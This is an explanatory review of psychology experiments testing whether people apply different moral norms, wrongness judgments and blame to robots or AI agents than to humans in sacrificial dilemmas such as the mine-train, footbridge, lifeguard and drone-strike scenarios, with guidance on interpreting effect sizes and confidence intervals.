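# Do people judge machines by different moral norms than humans? How robust the finding is

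## How the experiments work and what they measure

Since 2015, psychologists and roboticists have run experiments on whether people judge a robot or an artificial intelligence (AI) system differently from a human who makes the same choice in the same situation. Most of these experiments ask participants to read and judge a vignette, a short written story, usually one in which the human or machine must either let several people die or cause the death of one. Researchers still disagree about the results. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, whose design many later experiments copy, concluded that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots. Malle and Scheutz (2021) later reviewed the research in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* and concluded that people impose the same norms on both. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*,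 extend that conclusion to blame, at least for machines that people see as autonomous. The disagreement comes partly from conflicting evidence and partly from the word "judge", which covers several questions. People may judge a machine differently from a human on one of these questions and the same on another.

### The mine train story

The standard vignette adapts the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Malle and colleagues moved the puzzle into a coal mine, where readers can easily picture either a person or a robot working. The wording below follows the slightly improved version in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021).

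Participants read about an agent (the decision-maker) who is inspecting the control system for trains that carry miners through a mine. For some participants the agent is "a repairman", and for the others it is "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot". The agent spots four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its path, it will crash into a wall and kill all four. If the agent flips a switch, the train will run onto a long side rail and slow down, and the four will live. But the train will kill a single miner who is working on that side rail, wearing a headset against the noise of a power tool. In the last line, participants learn whether the agent flipped the switch.

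Two agents and two decisions make four versions of the story. A computer randomly assigns each participant to one version, so the four groups should differ only by chance in age, temperament, religion and everything else. If their average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the cause must be the words the researchers changed. Participants are usually adults who take part online for a small payment, around half a dollar in several of these studies. After each judgment, they also type a sentence or two explaining it, and these explanations turn out to be important.

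The rest of the text stays the same, so the robot "recognizes" the danger and "decides" what to do, just as the repairman does. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues assume from the identical descriptions that readers credit both agents with similar capacities. That seems a little generous, because readers have met repairmen but never this robot. They have to imagine it, and two participants may imagine quite different machines.

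### Three questions about the same act

A norm judgment concerns what an agent may, should or must not do. In the mine story, researchers can ask for one before the last line, while the decision is still open, with a yes-or-no question about whether it is morally permissible for the agent to switch the train. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychology of moral judgment, describes norm judgments as instructions that guide action, which is why people can make them in advance. It also separates permissions ("acceptable"), prescriptions ("should") and prohibitions ("forbidden"). Survey respondents do not treat these as interchangeable, even though some of them are in formal logic, where whatever is permissible is not forbidden. Two studies of "norms" that use different words may therefore not have measured the same thing. Someone who calls the switch permissible may also think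 that standing by is permissible, so a permissibility question alone can show that people would allow a robot to divert the train, but not that they *expect* it to.

A wrongness judgment comes after the act. Participants learn whether the agent switched the train and say whether that decision was morally wrong, again usually with a yes or no. According to Malle, people reserve this verdict for intentional violations of a moral norm and take the agent's reasons into account. He gives the example of a father who hurts his daughter while plucking sea urchin spines out of her foot. Hurting a child is generally forbidden, but nobody would call this wrong.

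Participants also judge blame after the act, but as a matter of degree. They move a slider from no blame at all to the most blame possible, which researchers score from 0 to 100. According to Komatsu and colleagues, blame depends on how important the violated norm was, but also on whether the agent meant to violate it, whether the agent could have prevented the violation, and whether the agent's reasons justified the choice. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* describes wrongness as more a judgment of actions and blame as more a judgment of agents.

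Because of these differences, a participant's answers about norms may not match their answers about blame. Suppose a participant thinks that anyone at the switch should divert the train, but the repairman freezes and four people die. The participant may think he made the wrong choice but blame him only a little, because they can easily imagine being unable to send a train at somebody. If they are less lenient toward a robot that also fails to act, they have applied the same norm to both agents but blamed them differently. A participant could also apply different norms to the two agents and still blame them equally, because other considerations happen to offset the difference.

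The claim that people hold machines to different norms is strictly a claim about norm judgments. Judgments of wrongness and blame are only indirect evidence about it, because using them requires assuming that no other difference between the human and the machine affected people's answers. Much of the disagreement is about how safe that assumption is.

### More blame overall, or a different pattern of blame

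Two kinds of difference between humans and machines can show up in the blame ratings, and people often run them together. One is a main effect of agent type, meaning that participants blame the machine more (or less) than the human on average, whatever it did. The other is the human-robot asymmetry, which concerns the pattern of blame across the two decisions. For each agent, take the blame for acting and subtract the blame for not acting. This is the agent's action-inaction gap. The asymmetry is the difference between the two gaps:

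asymmetry = (human blame for action − human blame for inaction) − (robot blame for action − robot blame for inaction)

A value of zero means people judge both agents by the same pattern. A positive value means that acting instead of standing by worsens people's judgment of the human more than their judgment of the robot. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented case | Human acts | Human stands by | Robot acts | Robot stands by | Asymmetry | Robot's average minus human's |
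|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

In case A the human's gap is 50 − 20 = 30 and the robot's is 40 − 30 = 10, so the asymmetry is 20, although both agents receive the same blame on average. In case B participants blame the robot 15 points more than the human for either decision, so there is no asymmetry. A general dislike of machines that make moral decisions would look like case B. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* makes a similar argument that such a dislike should apply equally to all the machines' decisions, so it cannot explain why people object to some of them and accept others.

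Case C has the same asymmetry as case A, but all of it comes from blame for not acting, since people blame the two agents equally for acting. Komatsu and colleagues call the difference between robot and human in blame for not acting the "primary" asymmetry. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* uses the term more strictly, for a reversal in which people blame the human more for acting and the robot more for not acting. None of the three invented cases contains a reversal. From here on, "asymmetry" means only the difference between the two gaps.

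### One agent each, or both

In the design described so far, each participant reads about only one agent, which researchers call a between-participants comparison. Participants who read about a robot don't know that others read about a human, so they can't tailor their answers to the comparison, for instance by trying to be fair or consistent. But people use the slider differently, and one person's 40 may be another person's 70, so researchers need large groups to average out these differences. People who read about a robot may also silently rate it against other robots, in which case equal numbers need not mean equal blame.

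A within-participants comparison gives both stories to the same person. Differences in how people use the slider then largely cancel out, so the same number of people yields a more precise estimate. However, the purpose of the study becomes obvious, and the first story can affect the answer to the second. Scheutz and Malle, in an early draft of *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, combined the two methods by having participants judge one agent in full and then answer the wrongness question again for the other. They raise the possibility that people judge the second agent by comparison with the first, so that a human who does nothing may look worse to someone who has just read about a robot that did nothing. The cleanest test in a mixed design therefore uses only the first agent that each person judged.

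### When participants reject the question

Some participants will not treat a robot as something that can deserve blame. They write that it has no moral compass or no conscious thought, that it is "just a robot", or that it only runs a program and the programmers should answer for the deaths. Researchers detect this refusal, called disqualification, in the reasons participants type. Komatsu and colleagues searched those reasons for keywords and checked the matches by hand.

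They reasonably expected disqualification to be more common for blame than for norms. Participants can say what a robot should do if they assume only that it can follow rules, but to blame it for a choice in a dilemma, they must assume that it can weigh conflicting reasons and choose for itself.

The slider has no position for "this question makes no sense", and *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports that participants who reject the robot as a target of blame often set blame to zero. A zero can therefore mean that the robot did the right thing, that it did something terrible for which only its makers are to blame, or that a robot can't be blamed for anything. The average blame rating doesn't distinguish between these meanings.

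These zeros lower the robot's overall blame, and they can also produce an asymmetry when people apply the same norms to robots and humans. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that everyone who accepts the question gives either agent 50 for acting and 20 for standing by, but a third of the robot group answers zero in both cases. The robot's averages fall to about 33 and 13, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 to 20. The formula then yields an asymmetry of 10.

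Researchers usually deal with this by repeating the analysis without the participants who rejected the robot as a target of blame. This removes the spurious zeros but weakens the random assignment, because the exclusions come only from the robot group. The analysis then compares people in general, who judged a human, with people who are willing to blame a robot. An asymmetry is more trustworthy if it appears both with and without the exclusions than if it appears in only one of the two analyses.

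### Side effects and means

The mine story is a sacrificial dilemma, in which the agent can save several people only by doing something that kills another. Philosophers divide such dilemmas by whether the rescue depends on the death. In a side-effect dilemma, such as the switch version of the trolley problem, the agent foresees the death but does not need it to save the others. In a means dilemma, the agent uses the victim's body to save the others, as when someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. People tend to find killing as a means harder to accept, even when the numbers killed and saved are the same.

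A death is a side effect if the rescue would still work without the victim, and a means if it wouldn't. In the story above, the train would lose speed and the four miners would live even if the side rail were empty, so the death is a side effect. Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story so that the train slows down *because* it hits the single miner, which makes the death a means. In a third variant, which Komatsu and colleagues also used, the agent opens a chute so that a loaded cart drops onto the track, and a worker falls to his death with it. This is more gruesome than a switch, but the cart stops the train, so the death is still a side effect.

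This works only if the wording is exact, and it has not always been. Scheutz and Malle concede that one of the 2015 vignettes could be read in two ways, and that participants may have read it one way for the human and the other way for the robot. They add that their rewrite also put more emphasis on the four lives "saved", which could change answers by itself. Comparing the two versions therefore combines the effects of at least two changes.

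### Reading the numbers

Norm and wrongness judgments are mostly yes-or-no answers, so the natural measure is the difference in percentage points between groups. If 60% of one group and 50% of another call the switch permissible (invented figures), the difference is 10 percentage points. It is also correct to say that 20% more of the first group call it permissible, but that makes the difference sound twice as large.

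A difference in blame is easiest to picture in points on the slider, but points can't be compared across studies that use different scales. Cohen's *d* allows that comparison by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If the robot gets 10 points more blame than the human for standing by, and ratings have a standard deviation of 30, then *d* is 0.33. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.33, the ratings overlap so much that many people in the lower-blame group give more blame than the average person in the higher-blame group.

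Researchers can calculate *d* for the asymmetry itself in two ways. In case A above, dividing the asymmetry of 20 by 30 gives 0.67. A common formula based on the test statistic gives half of that, 0.33, for the same data. The values Komatsu and colleagues print for the asymmetry are close to the halved version, judging by the averages beside them. A reader who compares a halved value with an ordinary *d* for two groups will underestimate the asymmetry.

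Eta squared (η²) measures the share of all the variation in the ratings that goes with a given factor, such as agent type. It runs from 0 to 1. For two groups of equal size it follows directly from *d*:

η² = *d*² / (*d*² + 4)

A *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an eta squared of about 0.01, and a *d* of 0.5 to about 0.06. The values look tiny because people differ so much for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Many papers report *partial* eta squared, which leaves out the variation due to the other factors in the design, so it is the same or somewhat larger.

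A confidence interval shows how precise each of these figures is. It is a range around the estimate, and it is narrower when answers vary less or there are more participants. If researchers ran the same study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. Estimating the asymmetry precisely takes a large sample because it combines four averages, each with its own error. In case A, if the standard deviation is 30 and each version of the story has 50 participants, the estimate of 20 points has an interval from about 3 to 37. With four times as many participants (800 in all), the interval would be half as wide, from about 12 to 28.

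If the estimate in the smaller study had been 10, the interval would have run from about −7 to 27, and the result would not have been statistically significant because that range includes zero. This would not show that people judge humans and robots alike, since the range also includes an asymmetry larger than the one in case A. A null result supports sameness only if the interval is both narrow and close to zero. It is also a mistake to conclude that people judge the two agents differently because the action-inaction gap is significant for the human but not for the robot. Showing that the gaps differ requires testing the asymmetry itself, because they may be almost equal, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it.

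## The case that machines are held to different norms

People hold machines to different norms when some consideration, such as the number of lives at stake, counts for more or less in their judgment of what a machine should do than of what a human should do in the same position. Merely liking or disliking machines is not enough. The idea isn't strange, since people already adjust norms to the agent. They expect a lifeguard, but not a sunbather, to swim out to someone in trouble. They might also let a repairman do nothing at the switch because killing a man is too much to ask of anyone, and it isn't obvious why a repair robot should get the same allowance.

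If people hold machines and humans to different moral norms, their judgments of the two should differ before the agent decides as well as afterwards. They should also differ in stories that don't involve trains. There is some evidence for both predictions.

### The 2015 experiments

Malle and colleagues were the first to compare how people judge a human and a robot on permissibility, wrongness and blame together. They ran two online experiments, with 157 and 159 participants. The yes-or-no answers were as follows:

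| Judgment | Human | Robot | Robot minus human (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the train is permissible | 65% | 78% | 13 |
| Switching the train was wrong | 49% | 13% | −36 |
| Standing by was wrong | 15% | 30% | 15 |

Blame followed a similar pattern. Participants blamed the robot more than the human for standing by. They blamed the human more for switching the train than for standing by, although most thought he was permitted to switch it. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the robot's blame as about equal for either decision. The action-inaction gap was therefore positive for the human and close to zero for the robot, so the asymmetry was positive.

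These answers make a good case for different norms. All three kinds of judgment moved in the same direction, and for wrongness the order of the two choices reversed. More people objected to the human when he switched the train than when he did not, while the opposite was true for the robot. Neither a general dislike of robots nor a general reluctance to judge them can produce that reversal.

But only the permission answers are norm judgments in the strict sense, and they are the weakest part of the result. Their p-value was .08, above the usual threshold of .05. If people's opinions of the two agents were the same, a difference at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time. If each agent had about 80 readers, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point difference runs from about −1 to 27 points. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) put the permission question to a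 larger sample and found identical figures for human and robot. Most participants also permitted *both* agents to switch the train, so even at face value the result shows a difference in how many people grant the permission, not an act that people allow robots and forbid humans.

The subtitle's claim that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots therefore rests mainly on the wrongness answers. Assuming about 40 readers for each version of the story, the 36-point difference for switching the train has an interval of roughly 17 to 55 points, too large to put down to chance. The 15-point difference for standing by is less certain, with an interval of about −3 to 33 points. So participants were clearly more willing to accept the sacrifice from a robot than from a human, but the evidence that they were more inclined to condemn the robot for refusing is weaker. About 70% did not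 call it wrong for the robot to let four miners die, some of them perhaps because they didn't think a robot could do wrong at all. Only a minority of participants fit the popular version of the finding, in which people expect a robot to sacrifice the one.

The gap between the human and the robot in the wrongness answers is also larger than the permission answers can explain. Thirty-five percent of participants said switching was impermissible for the human, and 22% said so for the robot. If people called an act wrong whenever they thought it impermissible, roughly the same percentages should have called it wrong. Instead, 49% called it wrong for the human and 13% for the robot, so the gap grew from 13 points to 36. Some of this could be sampling error. The rest would have to come from something people consider only once they know what the agent did, such as what they imagine it was thinking.

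Someone who thinks people hold machines to different norms could reasonably reply that asking whether an action is permissible is too blunt, and that asking what each agent *should* do would be fairer.

### Using one person to save the others

Chu and Liu (2023), in *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, ran one study of the norms that participants imposed on a human and on a robot, and a second study of how participants judged the agents' decisions. Both studies used the trolley switch and the footbridge push. In the switch case, participants imposed similar norms on the two agents, favouring saving the larger number of people. In the footbridge case, more participants thought the robot should push than thought the human should.

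This is more direct evidence than the wrongness answers from the mine, because it concerns what the agent should do and leaves no room for opinions about how the agent did it. In the second study, the decision that participants required more was also the one they judged more moral, for both agents and in both dilemmas. That somewhat supports reading the 2015 wrongness answers as a sign of different norms, but it doesn't justify the same inference from blame.

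However, the difference appeared in a different kind of dilemma. The miner's death is supposed to be a side effect, like the death in the trolley switch case, where Chu and Liu found similar norms for humans and machines. An ambiguity that Scheutz and Malle conceded in a 2015 vignette could reconcile the results. If some readers thought that the repairman was using the single miner to stop the train, while the robot was only diverting it, then part of the 2015 result belongs with the footbridge case, where one person is used to stop the trolley.

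The footbridge dilemma differs from the switch dilemma in more than the victim's role. Chu and Liu call the switch dilemma impersonal and the footbridge dilemma personal, because in the latter someone has to push a man to his death by hand. People may think that using a person in this way is forbidden for humans but permitted for machines, or they may only think that it is too much to demand of a human. A participant who believes that a human may push the man but doesn't have to would probably say no when asked whether the human should. The norms for the two agents would still differ, but people would be excusing the human and not the robot from pushing the man, rather than giving the robot special permission to kill.

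PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which people granted machines no such licence when judging the push itself. Participants considered an AI's action in the trolley dilemma less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's, but on the footbridge the type of agent made no difference. Ratings of how moral or wrong the decision was did not depend on the agent in either dilemma. This is close to the opposite of what Chu and Liu found. The questions were different, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to treat the footbridge as settled.

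### Fair shares and innocent victims

The differences in the mine and footbridge cases both favour machines that save more lives. By contrast, Kneer and Viehoff (2025), as described by Chen and Xie, found that when resources are scarce, people more often judge that an AI should choose fairness over maximising welfare than that a human should. When people want different things from a machine and a human in the same situation, the split is called a "value fork".

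In a hypothetical case, a hospital has one course of a drug and two patients who need it, one of whom would benefit slightly more. Someone who wants to maximise welfare would give the drug to that patient. Someone who cares about fairness may prefer to draw lots so that each patient has an equal chance, even though the expected benefit is slightly lower. In theories based only on total benefit, a fair chance has no value of its own.

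This result and the mine result are hard to explain with one special rule for machines. In the mine, people seem to want the robot to be more willing than a human to pursue the greater total benefit, while with scarce resources they want the AI to be less willing. Very speculatively, people may see an allocation system as a kind of public office, which they expect to be impartial, and a repair robot as a tool for preventing accidents. The comparison of human and AI doesn't test that idea.

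Sundvall and colleagues weighed a different consideration, innocence, against the number of lives saved. They also wanted to avoid a weakness of the trolley problem, in which saving more people always requires acting and sparing the one always requires doing nothing. People might just be more forgiving of a human who freezes than of a machine that does. In their story, a human or robot lifeguard sees two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into cold water and drift apart, and the lifeguard has time to reach either the innocent fisherman or the two motorboaters who caused the accident. Both options require the lifeguard to act.

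In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking adults each read about either a robot or a human lifeguard making one decision and rated their moral approval on a 7-point scale. They approved of the robot 1.01 points more when it rescued one innocent fisherman than when it rescued two guilty motorboaters (*d* = 0.60). For the human, the difference was only 0.31 points, with an interval that included zero. Two more experiments, with 186 and 266 visitors to a Helsinki library, had similar results, though these varied somewhat with how the text described the robot. In all three, the test of whether the pattern of approval differed between robot and human was barely significant, with p-values of about .04. A solid effect would usually produce more varied p-values, some of them much lower.

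The Finnish public broadcaster Yleisradio then put the robot version on its website, where about 19,000 people answered. On a 7-point scale of acceptability, they rated rescuing the fisherman 6.32 and rescuing the drunk motorboaters 2.94. In another version, where a motor fault had caused the crash and nobody was guilty, they rated saving the one person 4.93 and saving the two 5.10. This preference is surprisingly small if people above all want robots to save as many lives as possible, but everyone answered the two versions in the same order, which may have affected the second set of ratings. The survey had no human lifeguard, so it doesn't show whether people would have judged a human differently.

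Three larger experiments made that comparison and separated the effect of guilt from the effect of numbers. Each participant read about either a human or an android, a robot that looks like a human, and rated both possible rescues.

In the first of these, with 912 participants, either the lone fisherman or the two motorboaters were drunk and at fault. Participants rated rescuing a guilty fisherman and leaving two innocent motorboaters 0.69 points less acceptable for the android than for the human (*d* = 0.25). But they rated the android and the human practically the same for rescuing two guilty motorboaters and leaving an innocent fisherman, the decision that had made robots look worse in the earlier experiments. A Czech repeat with 811 volunteers found a difference of 0.40 points for rescuing the guilty motorboaters and 0.76 points for rescuing the guilty fisherman.

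In the last experiment, with 915 participants, the people in the water were either all equally guilty or all equally innocent. Participants rated saving one person instead of two 0.49 points less acceptable for an android lifeguard than for a human one. When the lifeguard saved the two, their ratings did not differ between the android and the human. This is probably the best support in the series for the idea behind the mine result, because both options were rescues, so greater tolerance for humans who do nothing cannot explain the difference.

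### Outcomes for machines, intentions for humans

The differences described so far still need an explanation. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) propose that people judge machines by their outcomes and humans by their intentions. They wrote more than 80 scenarios on topics including car accidents, hiring, surveillance and the misuse of a national flag. They randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to a human or a machine version, with 150 to 200 people in each condition.

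In many scenarios, participants rated how harmful the action was, how intentional and how wrong. Hidalgo and colleagues then estimated wrongness (*W*) as a function of perceived intention (*I*) and perceived harm (*H*), separately for humans and machines:

*W* = *f*ₕ(*I*, *H*) for humans

*W* = *f*ₘ(*I*, *H*) for machines

Using more than 27,000 individual responses, Hidalgo and colleagues found that people judged the wrongness of a machine's action mainly by its harm, whereas they judged a human's action by harm and intention in combination. For humans, the same harm therefore counted for more when it seemed deliberate.

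The idea that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by outcomes fits the mine dilemma fairly well. A repairman who flips the switch knowingly sends a train at a man, whereas one who stands by need not have intended anybody's death. For the robot, the comparison is only between one death and four. The human should therefore look worse when he acts and the robot when it does not, which matches the 2015 answers about wrongness. The footbridge dilemma fits too, because using a man to stop a trolley makes the harm to him look more deliberate, which should count against a human more than against a robot. However, Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the mine experiment with 200 people and found only a slight, non-significant difference in the expected direction, which weakens the fit.

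The principle also accounts for cases where people are harder on the machine. In a scenario where a tree falls in front of a car and causes an accident, participants excused a human driver more readily than a self-driving car. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see the human's accident as misfortune and the machine's as an error. They add that people tend to attribute either a lot of intention or very little to a human, but a narrower range of intention to machines. People can therefore excuse or condemn a human fully, while their judgments of machines usually fall somewhere in between.

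In scenarios about discrimination, by contrast, participants judged a human who made a biased hiring or admissions decision more harshly than a machine that made the same decision, and gave the human more credit for correcting a bias. This could be consistent with Kneer and Viehoff's finding that people want fairness from an AI more than from a human, though the two results seem at odds. People may hold an AI to a stricter norm for dividing scarce resources and still condemn discrimination more when a human commits it, perhaps because they suspect the human of prejudice. So how harshly people judge an agent may not show which norm they hold it to.

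The model has a serious weakness, which Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge. It treats perceived harm and perceived intention as ordinary inputs, but these are ratings that change depending on whether the agent is a human or a machine. They call this a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even its users don't believe. Random assignment does not make the people who saw strong intentions in a machine comparable to those who saw strong intentions in a human. People who credit a machine with strong intentions may be unusual in other ways that could affect how wrong they think its actions are.

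Differences in perceived intention could explain the results without different norms. Suppose everyone accepts that no agent may deliberately harm a person. If readers see the repairman's act as deliberate and the robot's as less so, they will condemn the repairman and excuse the robot under the same rule. Ruling this out requires showing that people judge the two agents differently even when they perceive the same intention and the same harm. The two functions are meant to allow that comparison, but the heroic assumption undermines it. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) later examined the role of perceived agency in a dedicated experiment, reported in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*.

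### One norm or several?

The simplest version of the view is that people want machines to save the most lives or do the most good overall, more than they want humans to. The table compares that rule with the choices people judged.

| Choice | What people favoured more for the machine | Does the rule predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the mine train or stand by (Malle and colleagues) | Switching | Yes |
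| Switch the trolley or stand by (Chu and Liu) | Neither | No |
| Push a man off the footbridge or stand by (Chu and Liu) | Pushing | Yes |
| Divide scarce resources fairly or for the greatest benefit (Kneer and Viehoff) | Dividing them fairly | No |
| Rescue one innocent or two guilty people (Sundvall and colleagues, early experiments) | Rescuing the innocent person | No |
| Rescue one or two people, all equally guilty or innocent (Sundvall and colleagues) | Rescuing two | Yes |

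The findings on fairness and innocence are harder to reconcile with the rule than the trolley switch result. If most people already want a human to divert the trolley, there is little room to want it more from a robot, which could explain the switch result. "Outcome" could be defined broadly enough to include whether the survivors deserved to live and whether each patient had an equal chance, but the rule would then fit almost any result, and a designer could no longer use it to work out what people want a machine to do.

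Sundvall and colleagues suggest that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out in the story, so a bad decision looks worse when a robot makes it, while a good one looks about the same. Across their pooled experiments, participants rated robots 0.29 standard deviations lower than humans for rescuing the guilty, but only 0.06 lower for rescuing the innocent. On average, people preferred saving the innocent over the guilty and two lives over one, whether the rescuer was a robot or a human. They judged robots more strictly, but the norms they applied could be the same for both.

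There are signs that people also weigh innocence and the number of lives differently for machines. In the experiment with 912 participants, people who judged the human considered innocence but not the number of lives, while people who judged the android considered both. But across the pooled experiments, innocence counted for more with robots than with humans, and the weight given to the number of lives did not differ significantly. The difference for innocence was no longer statistically significant when Sundvall and colleagues used a model that allows the true effect to vary between experiments. It is therefore hard to say with confidence which consideration gains weight when the agent is a machine.

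Stricter treatment of machines doesn't explain everything either. In one of the experiments, with 446 participants, a lifeguard could rescue either one guilty motorboater or one innocent fisherman. Participants overwhelmingly preferred the rescue of the fisherman, so a lifeguard who chose the motorboater plainly violated the norm. If people punish machines more for violations, they should have judged the robot lifeguard more harshly than the human one, but they did not do so significantly. Sundvall and colleagues suggest that limited statistical power may explain this, and that people may judge all agents alike when the right answer is obvious.

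Stricter enforcement of a shared norm also can't explain the reversal in the 2015 wrongness answers, because it would rank the options in the same order for both agents. That reversal, the footbridge result and the value fork are the findings hardest to explain without norms that differ in content. The last two bear on norms directly because they concern what an agent should do. The reversal is more dramatic, but it comes from judgments made after the act, in an experiment where the permission answers differed much less.

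## The case that norms are shared and only blame differs

The researchers who first reported different norms have since retreated from that claim. In 2025 Malle and colleagues published thirteen studies of trolley-like dilemmas in the journal *Cognition*. As Chen and Xie summarize them, people held humans and robots to similar norms, and the distinctive difference was that they blamed humans less than robots for choosing not to act. On this view, people think the repairman and the robot should do the same thing at the switch, but they blame the repairman less when he doesn't do it.

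### How the claim became narrower

The difference in permission was already the weakest part of the 2015 result, and it shrank when Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 127 participants. They found that 73.5% permitted the robot to switch the train and 65.4% permitted the human to, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .36). They also report that Scheutz and Malle later repeated the study in the United States and could not distinguish the norms for the two agents.

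Some researchers asked instead what the agent should do. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked this in *AI in the Sky*, using a military story in which a human pilot, a drone or an AI decides whether to launch a missile strike. Chen and Xie asked it about the mine train, with roughly 250 people reading about each agent. The table also includes answers about what the agent is permitted to do, which Komatsu and colleagues collected in the United States for the chute version of the mine story.

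| Question, asked before the decision | Human | Machine | Machine minus human (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the agent switch the train? (Chen and Xie) | 73.1% | 78.7% | 5.6 |
| May the agent open the chute? (Komatsu and colleagues, US participants) | 56.8% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| Should the agent launch the strike? (Malle and colleagues, AI) | 83.0% | 83.1% | 0.1 |
| Should the agent launch the strike? (Malle and colleagues, drone) | 83.0% | 80.0% | −3.0 |

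None of these differences is statistically significant, and they don't all point the same way. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that the norms are identical. The 95% interval for Chen and Xie's 5.6-point difference runs from about −2 to 13, so people may well expect a robot to switch the train somewhat more than they expect a human to.

Equal answers also mean less where most people already favour saving the larger number, a point that Chen and Xie credit to Kneer and Viehoff. The chute story is probably the best answer to this, because opinion there was close to evenly split and US participants still gave the robot no more permission than the human. (Japanese participants did give it more.)

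Blame did differ between humans and machines. Komatsu and colleagues report that Scheutz and Malle found an average asymmetry of *d* = 0.25 across studies with more than 3,000 US participants. If this is the halved form of *d*, the difference is about 15 points when ratings have a standard deviation of 30. This difference appeared only when the agents did not intervene.

According to the early draft by Scheutz and Malle, participants in 2015 gave the human 60 points of blame for switching the train and 12 for standing by, and gave the robot 40 and 29. The asymmetry was therefore 37 points, of which 20 came from blaming the human more for acting and 17 from blaming the robot more for standing by. The later average keeps only the difference for standing by, so the finding is narrower than it was in 2015.

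*Moral judgments of human vs. robot agents* (2016), by Voiklis, Kim and colleagues, is harder to classify. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz cite it as evidence that about two thirds of people readily accept the idea of a moral robot and judge it very much as they would a human. But *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites it, together with the 2015 experiments, as evidence that people apply different norms to robots, because they more often permit a robot than a human to sacrifice one person for four. If Voiklis and colleagues did find this, their study can't be an example of people applying the same norms but assigning blame differently.

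### An excuse that people can imagine

In the proposed explanation, blame depends on whether the agent acted intentionally, whether it could have prevented the harm, and whether it had good enough reasons. In the mine story, both agents recognize the danger, could flip the switch, and decide not to. Intention and preventability are therefore the same for both, at least as the story describes them, which leaves the agent's reasons and whether they were good enough.

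The story doesn't give the agent's reasons for standing by, so readers have to supply them. They can easily imagine themselves in the repairman's place, with a hand on the switch, looking at a man who doesn't know he is in danger. They blame the repairman less because they suspect they couldn't flip the switch either. In their 2021 review, Scheutz and Malle argue that people can't do the same for a machine because they can't imagine its experience of the situation. The robot let four people die when it could have saved them, and readers can't think of a reason that would count in its favour.

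When the agent does switch the train, readers don't need to imagine a reason, because the story makes it obvious that switching will save four people. That reason is just as good for a robot as for a human, which would explain why people blame the two about equally for acting.

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people reduce the blame they give the human, while the robot may receive the blame that anyone would get without that reduction. The gap in blame may therefore have more to do with humans than with robots, contrary to the popular idea that people are especially harsh on machines.

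The explanation predicts more than equal norms. The gap in blame for standing by should be larger among people who wanted the agent to act, since people who think standing by was right see nothing to excuse. The gap should shrink if the robot gives a reason people can understand. It should reverse if the human in a story has a better excuse for acting than for holding back.

Komatsu and colleagues tested the first of these in the chute experiment, with participants who said the agent was permitted to open the chute and then learned that it had not. These participants blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human (*d* = 0.53), with similar results in the United States and Japan. Among all participants the difference was only about 9 points, so it must have been small among those who thought opening the chute was impermissible. The explanation predicts this pattern, but the test is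 imperfect because Komatsu and colleagues treat a permitted rescue as a required one.

A more direct test would be to tell people the robot's reasons. If they blame the robot only because they can't work out why it held back, an explanation should reduce the blame. Scheutz and Malle conclude that machines will have to communicate their justifications for people to accept their decisions, but they infer this from the blame gap rather than from a test of what causes it. Komatsu and colleagues left the effect of a robot's explanations to future studies.

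The experiment in Scheutz and Malle's early draft fits the explanation less well. They gave 199 people the version of the mine story in which the single miner's death is the means of saving the others. It should be at least as easy here to sympathize with a repairman who refuses to act, since acting means using a man's death to stop the train. Yet people judged the human and the robot no differently on wrongness or blame. Blame averaged 41.6 points for acting and 21.5 for standing by, whichever agent participants read about. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because with about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of 10 points.

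The same participants then judged the other agent, and their answers suggest that people do not automatically sympathize with the human. Of those who read about the human first, 14% said it was wrong for him to stand by, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that stood by. This fits Scheutz and Malle's suggestion that people judge the second agent by comparison with the first. If readers always imagined the repairman's agony and excused him for it, it is not obvious why reading about a robot first would stop them.

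### The drone strike

The military story in *AI in the Sky* is a more demanding test, because here the human had a different excuse. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz took the plot from the film *Eye in the Sky*. During a secret drone operation, the military discovers that terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing. Military and legal commanders approve a missile strike, but then a child enters the blast zone. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the strike and risks the child's life or cancels it and risks the bombing.

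In Malle and colleagues' first study, 720 people each read one version of the scenario and judged the decision. The researchers excluded participants who denied that the machine could be a moral agent, which removed 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. They say that keeping these participants would not have changed how the agents compare, since most gave little or no blame whatever the machine did. But including those low ratings would shrink the difference between blame for the machine's action and blame for its inaction. Excluding half the drone group also weakens the comparison.

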